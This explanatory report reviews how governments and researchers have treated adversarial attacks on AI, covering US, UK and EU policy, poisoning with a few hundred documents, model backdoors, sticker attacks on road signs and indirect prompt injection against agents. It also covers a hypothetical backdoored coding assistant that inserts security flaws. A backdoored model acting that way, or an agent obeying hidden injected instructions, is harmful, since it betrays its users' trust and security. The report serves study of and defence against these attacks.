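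Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members included Matheny and Andrew Moore, a computer scientist who had recommended extensive testing at the White House workshop in 2016. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that adversarial attacks were already affecting commercial systems and that engineers had mostly treated protection as an afterthought. It recommended that agencies work out how their important AI systems could be attacked, and that dedicated red teams try to break them. The Defense Science Board had asked for red teams five years earlier. DARPA later started a programme called SABER to build a red team for AI on the battlefield.

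The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* finally replaced the 2016 paragraph with a section called "Securing AI", separate from one on building safe AI. The plan covered forged videos and manipulated social media in a different chapter, so readers could more easily distinguish accidents, attacks on AI and attacks using AI.

The 2023 section added a risk that none of the earlier research plans had described. Developers everywhere relied on a few software tools, and an attacker who tampered with one could compromise many AI systems at once. Officials called for better protection of those tools, alternatives to them, and research on red teaming and mathematical models of risk. They observed that an AI system must withstand every attack because an attacker needs only one to succeed.

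The wording became less accurate in one respect, because officials defined data poisoning as manipulation of "training or input data", which mixes poisoning with evasion. The two need different defences, since checking the training data does not stop someone from later putting a sticker on a road sign to fool the model. Neither update's security chapter mentions model extraction, although Tramèr and colleagues had copied commercial models in 2016.

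In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report the results of their red-team tests and how they protected their models from theft. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, was mainly about removing regulations and building data centres, but it was more specific about attacks than any of the research plans. It states that all AI in "safety-critical or homeland security applications" should be robust and able to alert people to possible data poisoning or adversarial examples. The plan also names the agencies that should act:

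- The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could share information about threats to AI. It would also tell companies how to respond to weaknesses specific to AI.
- The Director of National Intelligence would publish a standard for judging whether AI systems used by intelligence agencies are trustworthy.
- DARPA would lead a research programme on adversarial robustness, on understanding how models work and on keeping them under control.
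- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, would check foreign AI systems for backdoors.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would add AI to its instructions for responding to incidents.

This plan, too, uses the terminology loosely, giving "data poisoning and privacy attacks" as examples of adversarial inputs, though poisoning happens before the finished model receives any input. Its requirement for critical systems is worded with "should" rather than "must". CyberScoop linked the requirement to the previous administration's "secure by design" initiative, under which companies made voluntary commitments that critics had dismissed as a "pinky promise".

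The table compares the documents.

| Document | Attacks named | Action proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan, October 2016 | Contaminated data, modified algorithms, subtly changed objects | Research, with no agency named |
| Research plan, June 2019 | The same, plus evasion and model inversion | Research on provable defences |
| National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | Adversarial attacks, including on commercial systems in use | Red teams and a framework of threats for agencies |
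| Research plan, May 2023 | Poisoning, altered objects, imperceptible changes to images or sound, model inversion, compromised tools | Research on red teaming, protection of development tools |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Poisoning, adversarial examples, privacy attacks, backdoors in foreign systems | Tasks for named agencies |

### The plan that did not appear

The AI Action Plan promised a new edition of the research plan, with robustness among its priorities. Federal officials had already asked the public, between 29 April and 29 May 2025, how to rewrite the 2023 edition, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) from NITRD, which coordinates federal research on computing. The new plan would cover the following three to five years.

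On 20 August 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House science office was still due to produce its AI plan. There was no sign of one by early December, so the 2023 edition remained the most recent.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, names AI and autonomy as one of three priorities for battlefield dominance, along with undersea and space technology. Under homeland defence it calls for protecting data and networks from cyberattacks and espionage, but it doesn't single out attacks on AI. The discussion of battlefield priorities also omits such attacks, which is notable because the Defense Science Board had warned in 2016 that an enemy would try to make autonomous machines fail. The strategy supports a broader national security strategy and doesn't replace the AI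 research plan.

Progress on the rest of the AI Action Plan is hard to judge. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) sorted the plan's 103 recommendations by what the public record showed on 27 August 2026. Agencies had completed an administrative step, such as publishing guidance, for seven and partly carried out 54. Work was under way on nine, and the public record could not confirm progress on the other 33. The commentary does not discuss the information-sharing centre or the intelligence standard, but it reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published several evaluations of Chinese models, though nothing showed how agencies were using the results.

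The Wilson Center also describes a case in which an attack on AI led to a legal restriction. In June 2026 the administration temporarily limited non-Americans' access to a new Anthropic model after Anthropic's partners reported "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its developer's restrictions. The export control reduced the number of people who could try jailbreaks, but it did not make the model harder to jailbreak or stop American users from trying.

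### A taxonomy from the US standards agency

NIST's work has been less visible than the White House plans but is more useful to an engineer. The agency's *Adversarial Machine Learning* describes the known kinds of attack, the available defences and their limits. An earlier edition, dated 2023, had much the same aim of giving standards writers a common language. The current edition, from March 2025, has contributors from the American and British government institutes that test advanced AI.

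Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They then sort attacks by what the attacker achieves, adding categories for misuse and supply-chain attacks to the traditional three of availability, integrity and confidentiality. An index numbers each of the 23 kinds of attack so that a tester and a customer can be sure they mean the same one. Evasion, for instance, is NISTAML.022, and model extraction is NISTAML.031.

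Several entries go beyond anything in the national plans:

- In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that make a system use as much time or power as possible. The answers may be correct, but the service becomes slow or expensive.
- Clean-label poisoning uses training examples whose labels are right. A person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong, because the attacker has hidden the harmful pattern in the images or text.
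- Property inference reveals something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain disease, without identifying anyone's record.
- Prompt injection targets systems that follow written instructions. The attacker writes text that overrides the developer's instructions.
- In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts that text in a web page, email or document that the system will read later. The user may never see it.

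The index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. It could make an office assistant stop working, give a false summary or send private messages to a stranger. In 2016, fooling a model usually led to nothing worse than a wrong label, but an attacker can gain more from a generative system that can open files and send email.

Vassilev and colleagues state that the taxonomy is voluntary and creates no legal requirement. They decline to say how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use. A buyer can still write a contract that requires tests for certain attacks numbered in the taxonomy.

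### Britain's code of practice

In 2018 British ministers promised only to "consider" the House of Lords committee's request to cover the risks of AI in their cybersecurity strategy. In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart published guidelines for developing AI systems securely, with support from agencies in more than a dozen other countries. On 31 January 2025 the British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal.

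The code assigns duties to developers, to the organisations that operate AI systems and to those that control the data. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The code as a whole is voluntary, so "shall" binds only an organisation that says it complies. Some of its provisions correspond closely to attacks from the research:

- Developers and operators must analyse the threats to their systems. The code's examples of attacks to consider include data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.
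- Developers who train on public data must record where it came from. The code explains that people tend to discover poisoned data only after training, if they discover it at all.
- Developers who share a model must publish its digital fingerprint, so that others can check that nobody has altered it. In 2017 Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had reported in *BadNets* that 22 models in one public collection had none.
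- Developers who let outsiders query a model must use controls against attacks through that channel, such as a limit on the rate of queries.

The last provision would slow model extraction but wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues needed only 650 queries to copy a model of handwritten digits on Amazon's service. A limit of 100 queries a day would have lengthened the attack from 70 seconds to a week, but an attacker with seven accounts could have finished in a day. Query limits protect large models better, because copying them takes far more queries.

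The code also requires developers to test the security of a system before they release it, and recommends independent testers. NCC Group had suggested to the Lords that the government consider making independent checks compulsory. The code does not require them, even for the systems that had most concerned the company, those that guard computer networks. In April 2025 the European standards body ETSI published a technical specification based on the code, which gave companies outside Britain a version they could adopt.

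### A legal duty in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes furthest. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. Most of these systems are used in listed fields where a mistake can seriously harm someone, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing, border control and the operation of critical infrastructure. Others are safety components of products that already need approval under European law.

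The fifth paragraph of Article 15 concerns attackers. High-risk systems must withstand outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" five things:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which the act describes as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
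- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The European expert guidelines of 2019 had already named poisoning and model leakage, but companies were free to ignore them. Article 15 binds the "provider", usually the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. For example, an applicant might try to fool software that ranks job applications by adding white text on a white background, which the software reads but a recruiter can't see. The software's provider would have to consider this attack, take suitable measures, describe them in the system's technical documentation and declare that the system complies before selling it. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses compliance itself. A provider that fails in its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

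The duty does not specify how robust a system must be, only that the measures be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Given the state of the research, a numerical threshold would have been hard to justify, but without one providers are unsure what is enough. European standards bodies were supposed to settle much of this in technical standards, and a provider that followed those standards could presume that it complied with the law.

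The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties mainly because the standards were late. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. As a result, nobody had yet had to comply with Article 15 at the end of 2026.

The AI Act will largely not cover two of the examples that did most to bring adversarial attacks to officials' attention, the altered stop sign and the deceived weapon. Road vehicles have their own European approval rules, and Article 15 does not apply to them directly, although the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI in vehicles. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the armed forces' own testing remains the main safeguard for weapons.

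A separate duty already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind leading chatbots. Since 2 August 2025 they have had to test their models adversarially for serious risks, and to protect the models and the computers they run on with adequate cybersecurity. The testing covers jailbreaks and other attempts to make a model do harm. A company that builds a recruitment tool on such a model will still have to meet Article 15's requirements for the tool itself.

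## Which of the feared attacks happened, and how well defences worked

The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* of October 2016 listed three ways to compromise an AI system: contaminating its training data, modifying its algorithms and making subtle changes to objects. By 2026 there were examples of all three. In recorded cases, offenders mostly used simple methods, and researchers carried out nearly all the attacks that required much mathematics.

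MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. An early version of its case list, *Case Studies Page*, has 11 entries, and the catalogue had 42 by November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. The early list includes both MITRE's own physical attack on a face-recognition system and the Twitter users who made Microsoft's chatbot Tay abusive, so these totals are not counts of crimes. For each case, it matters who the attacker was and whether the target was in real use.

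### Contaminated data

In 2008 Nelson and colleagues ruined a spam filter by controlling 1% of its training mail. Attackers may need a much smaller share to poison a language model, which learns from so much text that no single attacker could easily write 1% of it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in experiments by Souly and colleagues in 2025, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

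The number of poisoned documents therefore matters more than their share of the total. If the largest of these models learned from 20 times as much text as the smallest, the same 250 documents made up a share one-twentieth as large. A developer who checks a random sample of the text is less likely to find the poison as the collection grows. The experiments stopped at 13 billion weights, well below the size of the largest models in use, so Banerjee and Aarne go beyond the evidence when they take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size.

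At least one person has poisoned a commercial language model without breaking into the developer's computers. In 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, collected the text and used it to train its model R1. Users could then get past the model's restrictions.

There is less evidence about offenders. MITRE's early list has two poisoning cases. One is the attack on Tay, which was at most partly poisoning. The other involved VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files.

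### Modified models

Researchers have planted backdoors in many models, including the large collections made for IARPA's TrojAI programme. A downloaded model can also carry ordinary malware. MITRE (2024) describes how researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid ransomware in ResNet18, a freely available image-recognition model, so that it ran automatically. This attack targets the computer that loads the file, and it works even if the model classifies every image correctly.

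Attackers seem to have concentrated on the systems around the model. In *MITRE ATLAS*, a talk hosted by NIST in September 2025, Liaghati (2025) described recent malicious attacks on the systems that host AI rather than the models themselves. To show that attacks on a model's integrity were already happening, Banerjee and Aarne cited the poisoning of DeepSeek's training data, not a case in which someone had altered a finished model.

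### Altered objects

The best-known laboratory attack on a physical object is the altered stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit. They first searched the whole surface of the sign for the areas where changes had the most effect. They then confined the changes to stickers in those areas, which looked like graffiti, and chose the colouring δ that minimised

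λ · size of (M · δ) + NPS + average of J(f(x + T(M · δ)), y)

M is 1 where there is a sticker and 0 elsewhere. The last term is small when the classifier f gives the label y that the attacker wants. It is averaged over photographs x of the sign from different distances and angles, and T shifts and tilts the stickers to match each photograph. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, as it did for the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues. λ sets how strongly the formula favours small changes.

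The stickers fooled the classifier in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. They fooled a second classifier in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames. But Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and knew their weights. They also cropped each picture to the sign before classifying it, whereas a car must first find the sign in a street scene.

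In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) thought this difference was decisive. They ran two widely used object detectors, programs that both find and label objects, on the photographs and videos from the stop-sign experiment. The detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as often as real ones. Lu and colleagues suggested that a detector frames a sign slightly differently each time, which disrupts a carefully placed pattern. Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to fool one of the two detectors.

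In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four car models sold by leading brands in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the attacks on public machine-learning models and counted on them also working on the cars. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that had introduced the attacks.

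One likely reason is that the cars remember signs. Once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker has to fool the car at every moment when it might recognise the sign, but to make a false sign appear, the attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose that there are n such moments, and that the attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

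chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of hiding it at all 20 moments, while a false sign that fools the car just 10% of the time has an 88% chance of fooling it at least once. This calculation is simplified, since neighbouring video frames are not independent, but Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a fuller model. When they took memory into account, the success rates of some published attacks fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker who knew the model.

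A test published a year later fits this account. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that false signs fooled the sign-recognition systems of cars from two leading brands in 97% of runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" warning as they drove past. The tests took place on one sunny afternoon, and a run counted as a success if the car displayed the false sign, whether or not it braked.

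MITRE reports that an attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system led to losses of more than $77 million. This is probably the case that MITRE's early list calls a "camera hijack attack". If so, the thieves controlled the images the system received and did not need stickers, glasses or a mask.

Researchers have also fooled a working email filter by copying it. According to *Case Studies Page*, Will Pearce and Nick Landers noticed that email headers revealed the score Proofpoint's filter had given each message. They trained a copy of the filter on those scores, studied the copy to learn what improved an email's score, and wrote malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter. The attack combined model extraction with transferability, neither of which the 2016 paragraph mentioned.

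### Were researchers and officials worried about the wrong attack?

Some researchers came to think that the attacker their field studied did not exist. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) called most papers on defences "toy games". One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to devise the fast gradient sign method. More than fifty papers used much the same rules. The attacker gets a randomly chosen picture that the model classifies correctly, and may change it only by a small amount, ε. The defender tries to keep the model's answer right.

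Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would have to make a change that nobody could see, and found no convincing case. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that looks for copyrighted video, but can crop the picture or add a wide border because viewers don't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch. A malware writer can change a program freely as long as it still does its harm.

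The stop sign example drew particular criticism because an attacker who wants a car to miss a sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues also argued that an impostor at a guarded entrance would prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise to printed glasses, because the disguise would fool the guard too. By that reasoning, the prosthetics in the 2016 plan were a realistic example, though not a subtle one.

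Four years later, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that attackers in practice use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial attacks a priority. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in February 2023, they described several pieces of evidence:

- They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.
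- A security company gave them about 9,000 phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) from July 2022 on which its detector had been unsure. Most were simply unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, they found tricks that criminals had used for decades.
- In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing.
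- Facebook's spam detection has several layers, which use a mixture of machine learning and other methods. A spammer has to get past all of them and does not receive an immediate verdict, which makes it hard to learn by trial and error.

A review of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences found that only three gave the cost of an attack in money and none counted the attacker's working time.

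The evidence supports Apruzzese and colleagues on the narrow question of whether real attackers use gradients. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. But the AI Incident Database is a poor place to look for deliberate manipulation, because it relies on public reports and mainly covers failures and misuse. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded at the end of their talk that they could not yet prove their claim.

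An attacker may also get a similar result without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that someone can make random changes to a file, keep whichever works best and repeat. The strategy is the same as in a gradient attack, except that the attacker guesses which changes will help instead of calculating them.

The objection therefore applies more to the research than to the White House's warning. The 2016 paragraph did not mention gradients, and a criminal who uses an old trick to fool a phishing detector is still carrying out an evasion attack. The problem with the wording is "subtle", which came from the rules researchers set for their experiments and describes few real attackers.

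### Hiding a Jeep from a drone

RAND, a non-profit research institute, examined the same question for the Pentagon in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). In its near-future scenario, American forces ("Blue") use cameras, radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy asset. AI examines the data because people have time for only a small part of it, and people then check what the AI finds. The enemy ("Red") tries to stop the AI from detecting the asset.

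Zhang and colleagues tested the cameras with a Jeep, a drone and printed patches covered in patterns designed to confuse object detectors. They gave Red full knowledge of the three detectors. Adding the patches to digital images cut detection almost to zero. The printed patches worked only at low altitude, because above about 100 feet the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. Zhang and colleagues estimated that hiding something from a distant aircraft might require patches the size of football fields. Even if a patch worked on 99% of video frames, a system recording 30 frames a second would still identify the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds.

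For radar, the researchers simulated foot-wide reflectors, which show up as bright spots. Placing them on vehicles lowered the detector's score for finding and naming the vehicles from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. Reflectors also attract attention, so they could lead Blue to send an aircraft for a closer look.

Zhang and colleagues ran the third test on software that identifies people by their voices, using Mandarin recordings of 100 speakers. They compared a calculated attack designed by Carlini and Wagner with three cruder changes.

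| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini and Wagner's calculated noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate (fewer measurements of the sound per second) | 32% |

The comparison somewhat understates what the calculated attack could do. Carlini and Wagner had designed it to make software transcribe the wrong words, and it could succeed at that every time. But unlike static, which anyone can add, it required full knowledge of the software and did not work reliably when played over the air.

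Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects were less of a risk to the Pentagon than academic papers implied, and that cheaper methods often worked better. They recommended combining several kinds of sensor, since a printed patch that fools a camera has no effect on radar. They also warned that a simple majority vote between sensors can fail. No attack was involved when an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, after two of its three sensor systems had failed to identify her correctly. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and each time discarded its record of her movement.

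The study covered only hiding. It left out decoys, which could waste Blue's time with false alarms. Research on road signs suggests that making something appear can be much easier than making it disappear. The study also left out attacks on digital images inside Blue's network, on the reasoning that an enemy who got that far could do worse damage. The findings are good evidence against one kind of attack, but a capable state might try many others that the study did not test.

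### Why few known cases may not mean a small threat

In July 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford University programme brought together security staff from companies, researchers, lawyers and officials. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), they agreed that most attacks had taken place in research settings and that much research assumed attackers had unrealistic powers, such as control of individual pixels. But they expected attacks to become more common, especially where criminals could make money or states could gain an advantage.

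Musser and colleagues also explained why attacks may go unreported. Many security teams lack the expertise to recognise an attack on a model. Organisations that do notice one have few trusted ways to tell others, and may not want to. Musser and colleagues feared that the problem would stay mostly unnoticed until long after attackers had begun to exploit it. Possible underreporting weakens any argument based on the small number of known cases, though it doesn't show that many are hidden.

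States have the resources for preparation that would not be worthwhile for a petty criminal. RAND's experiments show that such an attacker may need to know little about the model. On a simple image classifier with 73% accuracy, an attack with full knowledge reduced accuracy to 8%. An attacker who did not know the design and had none of the training data still reduced it to 18%, so keeping the model secret preserved only 10 percentage points of accuracy. These were digital attacks on small pictures, so the figures would not apply to a drone.

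A low average success rate can also be misleading when the stakes are high. Wang and colleagues found two combinations that worked every time. Because cars of the same model generally run the same software, an attacker who finds one could reuse it on thousands of cars.

Defenders were slow to prepare. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, said that almost 90% of the companies and government bodies in a recent survey were not equipped to protect their models. Anderson, who worked at Microsoft, later co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Its argument that researchers spend too much time on unlikely attacks is compatible with the survey finding that most organisations were unprepared.

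### How defences fared

Most of the defences that researchers proposed in the first years failed soon after publication. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference, and got past seven. Those seven relied on gradient masking, the flaw that had caused defensive distillation to fail in 2016. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that this paper and two earlier ones by Carlini and Wagner had shown to be weaker than reported.

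The failures led to better tests. One warning sign is a defence that seems to do better against a stronger attacker than a weaker one. An attacker who knows the model's weights can always ignore them and use the same attacks as one who doesn't, so if the weaker attacker succeeds more often, the test of the stronger one was incomplete.

Adversarial training held up better than most defences. Models trained this way have become more robust on standard benchmarks, but they still make far more mistakes on altered images than on ordinary ones. The benchmarks also mostly use the rules that Gilmer and colleagues criticised, so a good score does little to predict how a model will classify a stop sign with a bag over it.

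Other defences made models less accurate. Zhang and colleagues divided the training data among three models, so that Blue could replace one if Red stole it. Each model learned from less data and was 10% to 12% accurate under attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all of it. Shuffling the pixels of each image in a secret order made attacks much less effective, but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

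Retraining a model to remove a weakness can make it worse at its normal work, and some weaknesses may be impossible to fix. Musser and colleagues therefore expected organisations to keep using systems with known weaknesses and try to limit the damage. Blocking one attack can be easy once someone has noticed it, as with RAND's retrained radar detector, but the next attack may be different. The workshop participants did not want a new anti-hacking law for AI, since malicious attacks are probably already illegal under other laws, even if they involve no unauthorised access.

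The most useful protection has often come from the system around the model. Facebook's layers of spam detection and RAND's combination of sensors were intended to provide such protection. Cars' memory of road signs was probably added for reasons unrelated to security, but it defeats many attempts to hide a sign.

Defences against poisoning and backdoors are less developed. Banerjee and Aarne recommended securing the computers used for training, recording where data came from, inspecting finished models and monitoring their behaviour in use, but they judged all four seriously underdeveloped.

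### The 2016 wording and the threats of 2026

By 2026 language models were writing software and acting on people's behalf, so an attacker had more to gain from corrupting one. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a case in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers poison public code so that an AI programming assistant learns to add subtle security flaws when it works on American software. Its users could then no longer trust anything it wrote. Banerjee and Aarne considered simple backdoors of this kind already feasible. They also worried about "secret loyalties", in which a model would pursue an attacker's interests without any trigger, but thought models at the time were not yet capable of this.

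Attackers can also target an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, after its training, through indirect prompt injection. They hide a sentence in ordinary language in a web page or email that the agent reads, and they need no gradients or access to the model. Apruzzese and colleagues expected real attackers to prefer low-effort methods like this. Liaghati included attacks on generative AI that need no action by the user among the recent malicious ones. MITRE has since added techniques against agents to ATLAS, and according to Cunningham (2026), users can now filter the catalogue by how mature each technique is.

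The table compares the wording of 2016 with these later threats.

| Threat | Closest wording in 2016 | How well the wording covers it |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred poisoned documents in a language model's training text | "contaminating" training data | Well, though it gives no idea how little poison is enough |
| A backdoor in a model that others download | "contaminating" training data or "modifying algorithms" | Partly, because it does not mention behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears |
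| Malware in a model file | "modifying algorithms" | Loosely, since the model's answers may not change |
| Stickers that hide a road sign | "subtle changes to an object" | Well, except that the stickers are easy to see |
| A false road sign | "subtle changes to an object" | Poorly, because the attacker adds an object instead of disguising one |
| A hijacked camera | "prosthetics that spoof facial recognition systems" | Only in its purpose |
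| Instructions hidden in text that an agent reads | None | Not at all |

The paragraph does not cover hidden instructions because, in all three of its methods, the attacker corrupts the system or makes it misidentify something. An agent can read every word of a hidden instruction correctly and still obey it, because it treats the text as a command from its user. The classifiers that officials had in mind in 2016 did not take commands.
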